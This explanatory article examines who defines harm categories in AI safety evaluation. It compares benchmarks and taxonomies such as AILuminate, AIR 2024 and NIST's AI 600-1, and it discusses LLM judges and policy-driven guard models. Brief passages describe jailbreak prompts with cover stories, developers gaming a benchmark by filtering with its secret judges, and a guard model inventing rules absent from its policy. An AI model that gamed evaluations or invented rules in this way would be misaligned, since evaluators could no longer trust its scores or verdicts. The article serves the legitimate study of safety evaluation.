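# Who decides what counts as harm when organizations write their own AI safety categories

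## How a list of harms becomes a safety score

An AI safety score measures how often an AI system does things on a list of harms it is supposed to avoid. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, outside auditors use them to advise on deployment, and regulators have started to build them into their rules. Each list defines the harms it covers, and different organizations use different lists. A system can fail only on harms that are on the list, so whoever writes the list decides much of what a good score means.

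### The basic terms

Harm is damage to a person, group, organization or society. A hazard is a source of possible harm. A harm taxonomy is a structured list of harm or hazard categories, with definitions, that people use to test, filter or report on an AI system. A policy is a set of written rules for what falls inside a category and what the system should do about it, such as refuse or pass the conversation to a human.

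The developer trains the model, and the deployer puts it into a product for users. One company can be both. The EU's AI Act defines these roles slightly differently. Under Article 3, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a deployer is any organization that uses an AI system under its own authority, and a firm that builds a system around somebody else's model is a "downstream provider".

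A guard model is a separate model that labels an assistant's inputs or outputs as allowed or not under a taxonomy or policy, usually while the product is running. Its operator can update it without changing the assistant, but *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on one such model, notes that a guard model is "only as useful as the policy boundary it learns". An LLM judge is a language model that grades another system's responses, usually in bulk after a test. In red teaming, people deliberately attack a system to find where it fails, although CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, warns that evaluators now use the term in several senses. The violation rate is the share of test cases in which the system breaks the policy.

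### No agreed list of harms

Most of these definitions rely on the word "harm", but sources differ on what it covers. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, limits harm to injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment. That definition works better for helmets than for chatbots. If a chatbot tells a man when his ex-wife is seeing her doctor, no harm has occurred under this definition unless injury or damage follows. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, which proposes definitions for reporting AI incidents, also includes disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of human, labor and intellectual property rights. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety engineers' notion of harm increasingly includes some psychological harm. The glossary of the *International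 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines hazard, risk and safety in terms of harm but has no entry for harm itself.

Khan and Prithula (2026) argue in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* that no systematic or agreed list of harms exists and that writers rarely define harm precisely enough for serious analysis. They propose more than 66 types of harm in eleven categories, from bodily injury to the collapse of shared trust in knowledge. To show that the categories are not just their own preferences, they rate how eleven ethical theories regard each category, and report strong consensus on nine and moderate consensus on the other two.

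The check is less independent than it sounds because the ratings are Khan and Prithula's own reading of each theory. The theories also differ on which harms are worse. In their account, a utilitarian gives extra weight to irreversible harm, while a deontologist judges the act and cares much less about whether the damage can be undone. Two people could therefore accept all eleven categories and still disagree about which product is safer. Khan and Prithula concede that any taxonomy carries value judgments about "what counts as harm and whose harm matters".

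### A clinic tests its assistant

CSET divides the design of an evaluation into deciding what to measure, how to measure it and what the results mean. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, similarly separates choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and reporting. For a list of harms, a finer division into six steps helps because different people tend to make the decision at each step.

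In a hypothetical example, a medical clinic puts a chat assistant on its website to book, move and cancel appointments. An outside developer trained the model, and the clinic is the deployer.

The clinic's practice manager and the firm that installed the assistant first choose four categories of harm: medical advice, self-harm, privacy and harassment. These are sensible, but they leave things out. If the assistant books a cancer follow-up for the wrong month, a patient may suffer badly, yet the error fits none of the four categories. ISO/IEC write that the public takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it really means protected from recognized ones. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts with a method of scoring the answers. They found that 81% test only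 for known risks that the benchmarks' designers had defined in advance.

Next, somebody has to decide where each category ends. The clinic's receptionists answer "Can I eat before my blood test?" all day from a printed sheet. If the assistant answers it, a doctor on the staff might say that isn't medical advice, provided the answer matches the sheet, while the clinic's lawyer might say it is. Whoever writes the policy decides whether the reply counts as good service or as a violation.

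Using a familiar category name does not settle what the category covers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, studied five benchmarks whose designers all took their categories from the usage policies of major AI providers. The two researchers ranked 13 openly available models in each category and checked whether the benchmarks agreed on the order. The average correlation between rankings was 0.84 for fraud and deception but only 0.29 for privacy. They matched categories by name alone and call the analysis exploratory, but the low privacy figure is what one would expect if each team had defined "privacy" differently.

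The clinic's installer next writes 100 test messages for each category and has to choose how hard to make them. A patient who types "I want to hurt myself" is an easy case, while one who cancels everything after March and adds that it won't matter by then is a difficult one. The same assistant will score better on a set full of easy messages than on a set full of difficult ones. Harder messages can come from red teaming, or from real conversations if the clinic may lawfully use them. Most published tests are simpler than real use. Of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 68% rely on single exchanges, so they would miss a patient who reveals something over ten messages.

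The test writer's choice of prompts also affects how much the later steps matter. The builders of HarmEval, one of the five benchmarks, used an automated toxicity filter that kept prompts with highly toxic wording. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that scoring methods disagreed most over answers to those prompts and least over answers to prompts from StrongREJECT, whose builders had picked questions with specific, checkable answers.

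The assistant now produces 400 replies, and somebody must label each one as a violation or not. The clinic could pay nurses to do this, but the installer will more likely use an LLM judge. In that case, the engineer who picks the judge and writes its instructions decides what counts as a violation.

That decision can affect the score more than all the earlier ones. Khan and Hadfield-Menell scored the answers to each benchmark's prompts with every benchmark's scoring method. They generated each answer once and reused it, so any difference on a given set of prompts came from the scoring. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer marked about 97% of answers unsafe. The StrongREJECT scorer marked about 45% of the same answers unsafe, HarmEval's 35%, HEx-PHI's 29% and JailbreakBench's 12%. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost anything that resembles an answer as unsafe,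 while JailbreakBench's counts only answers that give specific harmful details.

The 97% is an extreme case from a scorer that gives nearly every model the same grade, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell exclude that scorer when they compare models. Without it, the range is still 12% to 45%. Across the whole study, changing the scorer affected the results more than changing the prompts did, but this held for only 8 of the 13 models, and the researchers call the finding suggestive. They also could not tell how much of the effect came from the judge model and how much from its instructions.

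LLM judges also miss things that people catch. Yu and colleagues built a small test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress, and compared their LLM judge with an expert on 30 items. The two agreed exactly on 77% of the items. Most disagreements arose where the expert inferred a meaning that was not explicit. Thirty items is a small sample, but this weakness is a concern for a category like self-harm.

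Suppose the clinic's labels come out as follows.

| Category | Test cases | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Self-harm | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Privacy | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| Harassment | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| All four | 400 | 40 | 10% |

The table doesn't show whether these results are good enough, because the clinic has yet to set a pass mark. If the manager picks 5% for every category, medical advice fails, and privacy and harassment pass. Self-harm passes if the rule is "no more than 5%" but fails if it is "under 5%". A hundred cases are too few to support so fine a distinction. With 5 violations in 100, the true rate for messages of that kind could plausibly be anywhere between about 2% and 11%. Yu and colleagues found that benchmarks typically report a single figure without such a range.

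Labelling an answer safe or unsafe may involve another pass mark. HEx-PHI's judge grades each answer from 1 to 5, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell counted 4 and above as unsafe. Counting 3s as unsafe too would have raised the unsafe rate or left it the same.

The pass mark sets what ISO/IEC calls tolerable risk, the level people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". ISO/IEC also lists cost effectiveness among the considerations. In the clinic, the manager chooses the 5%, perhaps on the installer's advice, with no input from wider society. The arithmetic would work the same way with 2% or 15%. It is also far from clear that one figure should apply to both a rude reply and a mishandled suicide threat. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed separate levels of severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.

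Finally, the clinic combines the results into an overall violation rate of 10%, or 40 violations in 400 cases. This is the number most likely to reach the clinic's board, but it doesn't show that one category has a violation rate of 30%. The board could instead ask for the worst category's rate, or for all four rates without a total.

Even the plain 10% contains a weighting, because the installer wrote the same number of cases for each category, and patients do not send messages in equal numbers. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate at which a system fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. To adapt the idea to the clinic, suppose that 50 of every 1,000 messages invite medical advice and 1 in 1,000 hints at self-harm. The test rates then imply 15 improper answers about medicine per 1,000 messages, and one mishandled self-harm message per 20,000. (This assumes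 that real messages are about as difficult as the test ones. If the installer wrote tricky cases on purpose, both estimates are too high.)

Counted this way, self-harm barely affects the total. To give it the same weight as medical advice, the clinic would have to decide that one mishandled self-harm message is as bad as 300 improper answers about medicine, which it may be. Somebody at the clinic has to choose a ratio, and whoever adds up the 40 violations has chosen one to one, probably without noticing.

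A reader who sees only "10%" cannot tell what any of these choices were. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend reporting every score with the details behind it, including the judge model and its version, the scoring instructions, the policy text, the threshold and the rule for combining results.

### Three kinds of list

The clinic's four categories are an organization-specific taxonomy, which an organization writes for its own product. The clinic could instead have adopted a public taxonomy, which a laboratory, standards body or academic group publishes for many organizations to use. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes one. The clinic could also have created a machine-generated taxonomy by giving a language model a description of the assistant, or a folder of patient complaints, and asking it to propose the categories.

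ISO/IEC tell the drafters of a safety standard to decide who will assess the hazards. The committee does this for hazards it already knows, and the manufacturer does it for hazards it identifies itself. The clinic's assistant raises the same question of who should decide what counts as a harm. A standards body, the developer, the clinic or a model could each write all or part of the list.

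## The case for one public list

Suppose the clinic is choosing between two booking assistants. One vendor reports a violation rate of 4% on its own list of harms, and the other reports 7% on a different list. The practice manager can't tell which product is safer, because the second vendor may have tested for more kinds of harm or written harder test messages. If both vendors had used the same categories, definitions, prompts and scoring, the manager could compare the two rates.

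Advocates of a public taxonomy make much the same case about banks. In its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, MLCommons complains that AI vendors cite their own evaluations while each bank builds its own tests, leaving risk managers, auditors and bank examiners with little to compare. As a result, it says, banks spend more on checks, deploy more slowly and worry about how regulators will react. Regulators can already compare banks' capital ratios because all banks calculate them in a standard way, and MLCommons asks for similar measures for AI agents. It also argues that realistic tests cost too much for any one bank or vendor to build efficiently alone, and that evidence is more credible when it doesn't come from the seller.

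Researchers benefit too, because they can use results from tests they did not run. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a survey of the field, reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" under ordinary use on AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. Every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers could not make these comparisons from company reports that each use different tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) found that safety evaluations were still "largely not standardized".

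MLCommons has an interest here because it runs the benchmark it recommends. The working group behind the benchmark has included people from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Vendors therefore help write the list, though no single vendor controls it.

### How MLCommons wrote its list

The MLCommons working group started at the end of 2023. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes how a few members drafted the taxonomy over ten weeks, with comments from the group at its weekly meetings. They reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies, over 50 safety testing datasets, over 50 research and policy papers, and more than ten sets of industry community guidelines. They also interviewed 12 civil society experts from outside the group. Then they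 wrote test prompts for the draft categories and used them to refine the definitions.

To get priority, a hazard had to meet at least one of three criteria:

- It leads to something that countries widely recognize as illegal, such as the crimes in the Model Codes for Post-Conflict Criminal Justice.
- It poses an especially high risk to society, as election misinformation does.
- It poses an especially high risk to individuals, as the release of private information does.

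This produced 13 categories, of which only seven had tests. In version 1.0, elections became part of "specialized advice", which left 12. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, sort them into three groups:

- **Physical hazards:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive).
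- **Nonphysical hazards:** nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property.
- **Contextual hazards:** sexual content, and specialized advice on medical, legal, financial or electoral matters.

The physical and nonphysical groups are meant as a minimum for every chatbot in every region. A deployer can switch off a contextual category that doesn't suit the product, so a publisher of erotic fiction could switch off the sexual content category.

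A chatbot may describe most crimes but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" them. For example, it can explain how a famous fraud worked but can't help plan a new one. The rule for child sexual exploitation is stricter, and even describing the abuse is a violation. Human graders must apply the written policy regardless of their personal beliefs, lean towards "benign" when a reply is truly ambiguous, and generally allow common knowledge that a search engine would return. This detail is valuable because Khan and Hadfield-Menell's privacy result suggests that a shared category name achieves little by itself.

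Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the policy, though written by an international team, uses American English and follows US cultural norms, and that the public had no formal comment period. Anyone could join the working group, but most members were researchers and engineers. A patient at the clinic would have had about as little say in this list as in the clinic's own.

### From twelve categories to a grade

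Three contractors supplied most of the test prompts. MLCommons drew a practice set and an official set at random from the same pool, each with 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per category. Developers use the practice set to find problems, while the official set is secret so that nobody can train a model on it. Half of the prompts ask for something harmful outright, and the other half add a simple cover story, such as a claim to be an AI safety researcher. Neither half represents an expert attacker who adapts to the model's replies.

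A group of guard models and LLM judges labels each reply as a violation or not. MLCommons also keeps the choice of models secret. A developer who knew which models they were could use them to filter a chatbot and get a perfect score for a product that was not perfectly safe.

The grade depends on a ratio:

relative score = the system's violation rate ÷ the reference system's violation rate

MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights, and using the worse of their two scores. If that score is a 2% violation rate, a system that breaks the policy in 1% of cases or fewer earns "Very Good". Between 1% and 3% is "Good", from 3% to just under 6% is "Fair", and 6% or more is "Poor". "Excellent" requires 0.1% or less regardless of the reference, which allows up to 12 violations in 12,000 replies.

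So "Good" means roughly as safe as the best small open models, not that anyone has decided 2% is acceptable. The clinic's manager had to choose 5% arbitrarily, but MLCommons avoids that choice for every grade except the top one. However, a product's grade can fall when small models improve, even if the product hasn't changed.

MLCommons still has the weighting problem. Every category supplies the same number of prompts and every violation counts equally, so a false and damaging statement about a politician lowers the overall grade as much as help with nerve gas. Buyers can look at the separate grades for each category, if they know to ask for them. The labels are also uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues tuned the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so the judges wrongly flag many safe replies. The same bias affects the reference system, so much of the error cancels out, but a result's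 margin of error can still span more than one grade.

MLCommons' website still calls the safety benchmark version 1.0, although insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reported a new version number when MLCommons added French that February. MLCommons now lists Chinese as well and reports 109 benchmarked models. A draft jailbreak benchmark, which uses images as well as text, keeps the same 12 categories. The main change in 2026 concerns how people will use the results. MLCommons' *AILuminate Global Assurance Program* (2026) announced a testing service for developers, a risk label that non-specialist buyers can read, and a framework for adapting the benchmark to particular regions, languages and industries.

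### A list built from laws and company policies

While MLCommons asked which hazards matter most, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) collected the rules that governments and companies had already written. Researchers from several American universities and AI companies read every line of eight government documents from the EU, the US and mainland China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. They extracted each risk and gave it the same name throughout. They did this by hand because a language model might have invented entries.

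"AI Risk Categorization Decoded" groups specific risks into progressively broader categories. For example, OpenAI prohibited tailored medical advice without a professional's review, and Google prohibited the unlicensed practice of medicine. The paper puts both rules under "advice in heavily regulated industries", which is part of "operational misuses", which in turn is part of "system and operational risks". The taxonomy has 4 categories at the top level, 16 at the second, 45 at the third and 314 at the bottom.

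The list's 314 risks make it look broader than it is. The researchers produced 72 privacy entries by combining each kind of misuse with each kind of sensitive data, and 60 discrimination entries by combining discriminatory acts with 20 protected characteristics. Those 132 entries make up 42% of the list. A list with 12 broad categories could cover many of the same risks.

The companies compared agreed more on broad categories of risk than on the specific risks within them. Every company's policies covered privacy violations, sensitive data, harassment and criminal activity. All but one set of policies also covered the celebration of suffering, monetized sexual content and child sexual abuse. But harassment contains 11 specific risks, such as threats and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), and no company named more than six.

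The three jurisdictions overlapped too. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* reports seven shared third-level categories but names ten, including automated decision-making, discrimination, privacy violations and advice in heavily regulated industries. Overall, the companies prohibited more kinds of risk than the governments regulated. The EU's AI Act set mandatory requirements for only seven third-level categories.

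There was one striking exception. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI warned against undermining workers' rights and worsening their jobs, and not one company policy mentioned it. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so part of the taxonomy's raw material has already expired.)

Covering more categories isn't always better. DeepSeek's policies covered the most, partly because Chinese rules forbid content that subverts state power or undermines national unity. The researchers call those rules censorship. A list compiled from such policies records what governments and companies prohibit, whether or not the prohibitions protect anyone.

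### NIST's twelve risks and the laboratories' own rules

NIST wrote its list for organizations that manage risk, not for scoring chatbots. The list appears in AI 600-1, the generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. In a draft, NIST said that a public working group had identified the risks through an open, consensus-based process. The group looked for risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

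The final version has 12 categories: information about weapons of mass destruction; confabulation, or false content presented as fact; dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias and homogenization; human-AI configuration, which includes relying on a system too much; information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene or abusive content; and problems from suppliers' components. NIST lists them alphabetically, so the order implies no ranking. The list includes bias, false statements and environmental damage, which AILuminate does not test for. Ghosh and colleagues call environmental impact "untestable", which is fair for a benchmark made up of single questions to a chatbot.

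Laboratories write their own usage policies, which list what customers may do with a model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* combines prohibitions that apply to everyone with extra requirements for high-risk uses. A late-2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibits hacking and unlicensed medical advice, but also real-money gambling and "unsolicited safety testing". The ban on unsolicited testing seems to protect OpenAI at least as much as the public.

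A company can also rewrite its policy at any time. OpenAI removed its prohibition on military and warfare uses in 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually reversed their bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026. Anyone who used those policies to define harm would have seen the definition shrink even though the danger had not changed. This is a good reason to keep a list outside the companies. But a public list compiled from company policies is still vulnerable to these changes, because an entry that every company drops will disappear from the next edition unless some government still names it.

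| List | Author | Drawn from | Categories | Treatment of severity | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | MLCommons | Existing taxonomies, datasets and papers; expert interviews | 12 | None: a reply is a violation or it isn't | Bias, accuracy of advice, environmental damage |
| AIR 2024 | University and company researchers | 24 government and company documents | 314, in four levels | None: the levels show detail | Risks that none of the documents names |
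| AI 600-1 | NIST | Public working group and comments | 12 | No ranking | Risks that generative AI neither creates nor worsens |
| Usage Policy | Anthropic | The company's own judgment | Three sets of rules | Prohibits some uses, sets conditions for others | Extra conditions for business-to-business uses |
| Usage policies | OpenAI | The company's own judgment | An unnumbered list of prohibited uses | Few distinctions; allows licensed advice if a professional is involved | The former ban on military uses |

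### Where medical advice lands

The clinic's patients often ask whether they can eat before a blood test. Suppose the right answer for one patient is no. The assistant could correctly reply, "No, only water for 12 hours." Or it could reply, "Yes, have breakfast, but check with your doctor," which is wrong and may spoil the test.

The AILuminate policy treats the correct reply as a violation and the wrong one as acceptable, because graders check only whether a reply contains advice and whether it contains a disclaimer, "regardless of whether the response appears to be true". Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards the benchmark doesn't cover. They probably had little choice, since a judge model can look for a disclaimer in thousands of replies, but checking the medicine would take a doctor. The clinic could switch the category off because it is contextual, but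 then the benchmark would flag neither reply.

NIST's list has no category for medical advice, but the wrong reply fits under confabulation, which the law firm DLA Piper (2024) summarizes as false or misleading content that users may believe. The correct reply would raise no such concern. NIST's list gives the more sensible result on this question, though it includes no test that produces a score.

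AIR 2024 lists medical advice next to the unsafe operation of autonomous systems because the policies it draws on mostly treat the problem as practicing without a license. China's rules on generative AI single out medical information services as a concern. DeepSeek and Baidu did not name that concern in their policies, and their disclaimers left users to bear the risk of inaccurate answers.

Anthropic would look at how the clinic has set up the assistant. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a third-party summary of the version in force since November 12, 2026, lists medicine among the high-risk areas, where AI recommendations require review by a qualified person and disclosure that AI is involved. Anthropic's earlier *Usage policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to output that consumers see, so they would cover a reply to a patient but not a summary that one business prepares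 for another.

OpenAI prohibits "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A standard fasting instruction is arguably not tailored, so either reply might pass. When the wording appeared in October 2025, some people took it as a ban on medical and legal answers. According to CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice*, OpenAI replied that nothing had changed and that ChatGPT would keep helping people understand health information. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) found that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request, and described the update as part of an effort to limit OpenAI's liability.

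Two vendors could therefore both report that they "test for medical advice" when one checks for missing disclaimers and the other checks for false statements. A shared definition would fix that. But if everyone adopted AILuminate's definition, the score would measure disclaimers, which matter much less to the patient than whether the answer is right.

### Slow, and limited to what is already illegal?

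Critics of consensus lists say that committees take too long, and that people from different companies and countries can agree only on what the law already forbids. The AILuminate categories give some support to the second complaint. Seven of the 12 (the three kinds of crime, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, defamation and intellectual property) cover conduct that is illegal in most countries.

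Vidgen and colleagues answer that illegality was only one of their three criteria. A chatbot that encourages an eating disorder violates the policy even where no law applies, and so does one that gives financial advice without a disclaimer. They also deliberately relied on international norms, because a list based on one country's laws would be hard to use elsewhere. Ghosh and colleagues add that the list is a minimum and that they expect some companies to be stricter.

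Public lists can go well beyond the law. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, test for psychological and social effects, such as whether a chatbot supports people's own learning. They ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, and the models avoided undesirable behavior in only 53.1% of the relevant evaluations. Hardly any of that behavior would be prosecuted. The ranking of the models changed with the weight given to each measure, so even a public list with open results doesn't settle which model is best. ImpactBench also joins several other public lists, including AILuminate, AIR 2024, NIST's profile and the MIT AI Risk Repository, which gathers risks from many published frameworks, so advocates of a single standard have to persuade people to choose one.

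MLCommons has a mixed record on speed. It drafted its categories in ten weeks and went from a first version to a graded benchmark within 2024, which is quick for a consortium of its size. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reported the launch that December and a promise of regular updates. MLCommons has since added languages and jailbreaks but kept the same 12 categories. Bias was already the subject of a study when version 1.0 came out, and MLCommons still lists it as excluded. The tests seem to change faster than the list of harms, perhaps because adding a category requires everyone to agree, while adding a language requires only translators and contractors.

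The holders' other reply is that nobody should expect one list to do everything. In its letter on banking, MLCommons asks that each safety claim be tied to a defined setting and a defined set of permitted actions, and rejects any general claim that a system is "safe". Vidgen and colleagues likewise warn that a good result for a general-purpose assistant does not carry over to financial advice, therapy or customer service. The clinic's booking assistant is a customer service product, so an "Excellent" from AILuminate would not show whether it books a cancer follow-up for the right month.

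## The case for each organization writing its own list

People who favor organization-specific taxonomies argue that harm depends on what a product does, who uses it and which laws apply, so tests based on a general list cover harms that hardly matter for a given product and omit some that matter a great deal. For example, an assistant could earn the top AILuminate grade and still tell the clinic's patients to eat before a fasting blood test.

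The clinic's manager would care most about self-harm, privacy and medical advice, so about 9,000 of AILuminate's 12,000 official prompts would concern other things, such as defamation and nerve gas. (The assistant shouldn't help with nerve gas either, but its developer has probably tested for that.)

The same content can be harmless in one product and harmful in another. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of talk about dating, which may be fine in a product for adults but not in one for children. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to agents, AI systems that act through software tools. One company may allow its agent to email a document that another company's agent must never send. Small differences in a rule's wording matter too, because an agent that tries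 and fails to delete a record has broken a rule against attempting deletions but not one against completing them.

Specialist industries provide some evidence that general lists miss important harms. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Bloomberg present a taxonomy of risks for financial services and test existing guard models on it. The models failed to detect most of those risks.

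Companies that test their own products seem to agree. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a 2025 pilot, run from Singapore, that paired testing firms with organizations that had deployed generative AI. The participants mostly used test sets made for the particular product. They rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check content safety in public-facing products. This shows what companies prefer, but it doesn't prove that their own tests catch more harm.

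### How to adapt a general list

Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, set out a method for writing an organization-specific taxonomy. They developed it at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, while testing chatbots for public services. It has three steps:

1. Collect the risks that are relevant to the organization's use of AI. Public lists such as the MIT AI Risk Repository and NIST's framework are good places to start, and some laws, such as the EU's AI Act, may be binding.
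2. Work out how each risk would appear in the actual product, and decide whether the organization can accept it.
3. Have the legal, product, technical and compliance teams check the result for gaps.

In the second step, the list becomes specific to the organization. Goh and colleagues imagine a manufacturer of aerospace parts. It may not need to worry about hateful content, but if its model invents a technical specification, the result could be a dangerous part. For a companion chatbot, they say, occasional false statements are acceptable but hateful ones are not. The chatbot example is less convincing, because a false answer could badly hurt a user who asks whether two medicines are safe to mix.

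Goh and colleagues add three rules to keep the list usable. It should focus on concrete, present-day harms and leave out abstract concerns such as existential risk. It should split a category only if the organization would handle the two parts differently. Its definitions should follow existing law where possible.

GovTech's list has three main groups: undesirable content, specialized advice and political content. Some categories have two levels of severity, so a user might get a warning for a derogatory stereotype but a ban for a call for violence. The definition of hateful content follows the characteristics that Singapore law protects. The test prompts include Singlish, the local form of English, and a question about where to buy "kpods", drug-laced vape pods that an American committee would be unlikely to think of.

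The team wrote 1,600 basic prompts, used standard attack templates to turn them into 33,600 harder ones, and tested two chatbots that were about to go public. Goh and colleagues report that the tests revealed problems in time to fix them before release. They publish no scores and no comparison with a general benchmark, so it's hard to tell how much the custom list contributed.

The clinic couldn't borrow this list unchanged. GovTech's medical category makes sense for a government chatbot, but it covers any text about health, including "healthcare access". Nearly every message to the clinic's booking assistant would fall under it, so the category would be useless there. This mismatch is consistent with the argument for custom lists. Goh and colleagues expect teams to switch off tests that don't suit the product, as they would for a biology tutor.

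### A policy supplied at run time

A custom list is of little use for filtering unless a guard model can apply it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains why getting a model to do this used to be expensive. To build a traditional classifier, people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy. The classifier infers the rules from these examples and never receives the policy itself, so the developer has to train it again if the policy changes.

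gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download in a larger and a smaller version, takes the policy and the content together as input each time it runs. It reasons about how the rules apply, then gives a verdict and an explanation. To change the rules, the organization edits the text. OpenAI based the model on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. It recommends the approach for harms that are new or changing, for subtle subjects, and for organizations with too few examples to train a classifier. The clinic would certainly have too few.

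OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) divides a policy into four parts. For the question about eating before a blood test, the clinic might write something like this:

| Part | Purpose | The clinic's version |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Sets the task and the form of the answer | Label the assistant's reply 1 if it violates this policy and 0 if it does not. |
| Definitions | Explain the key terms | "The sheet" means the fasting instructions below, which cover each blood test. |
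| Criteria | Separate violations from acceptable content | Violation: fasting advice that contradicts the sheet. Acceptable: advice that repeats it. |
| Examples | Show cases close to the boundary | "No, only water for 12 hours" is 0. "Yes, have breakfast, but check with your doctor" is 1. |

Under this policy, a guard model that works properly would pass the correct reply and flag the wrong one. AILuminate's graders would do the opposite, because they look for a disclaimer. This is probably the best argument for a custom list at the clinic, since the clinic has a sheet with the right answers and MLCommons doesn't.

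The guide also advises writers to avoid words like "generally", to state which rule takes priority when two conflict, and to send unclear cases to a person. In early tests, policies seemed to work best at 400 to 600 tokens, or very roughly 300 to 450 English words, although the model can give reasonable results with about 10,000 tokens. Adding more policies to the same prompt reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount. The clinic might therefore do better to run four short policies separately, though it would pay for four checks on every message.

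OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the results of three tests. In an internal test, OpenAI supplied several policies at once and counted a case as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under all of them. The larger version was correct in 46.3% of cases and the smaller in 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose model.

These figures make the models look less accurate than they are on individual policies. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only 47% of the time, if its errors were independent. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so outsiders can't work out the accuracy per policy.

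The two other tests used public datasets and reported F1, a score that is high only when a model catches most violations and raises few false alarms. Both versions scored 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking. On ToxicChat, which contains real messages to a chatbot, they scored 79.3% and 79.9%, slightly behind gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI took the rules for both tests from its own policies, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the model would apply rules written by a clinic manager.

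Outside researchers have tried less familiar rules. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models long policies written for particular applications and asked which rules a conversation had broken. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard found the exact set in 38.6% of cases when the rules were independent, but in only 2.0% once some rules had exceptions and conditions. When Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant context, the second figure rose to 42.3%. That is a good reason to keep policies short and simple. *SafePro* (2026) found that the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, with a custom policy, was much better at spotting unsafe professional tasks than a guard model with fixed categories, though general-purpose models acting as judges did better than either.

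OpenAI states two main limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. It can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and it is too slow and costly to run on everything. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that deserves a closer look. OpenAI also warns in its technical report that the model's reasoning, which the company promotes as a way to audit decisions, can contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the supplied policy.

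OpenAI developed the release with ROOST, a group that promotes open-source safety tools. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* argues that organizations should set their own content policies and not have to adopt OpenAI's. It says they may need to change their definitions quickly when new harms appear. It also argues that closed systems concentrate risk and leave many organizations without access to good tools.

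ROOST points out that nobody can withdraw a model once it is openly available. A deployer with a downloaded model and its own policy would have kept all its categories when OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses. But an organization is also free to write a careless policy, which the model may then enforce.

### Roblox's own rules

Roblox, an online game platform with many young users, wrote its own list and trained a guard model to apply it. The guard model supports a service that lets game makers use a language model to generate text, such as a character's dialogue. Roblox wanted to check both the users' prompts and the generated text (Roblox, 2025).

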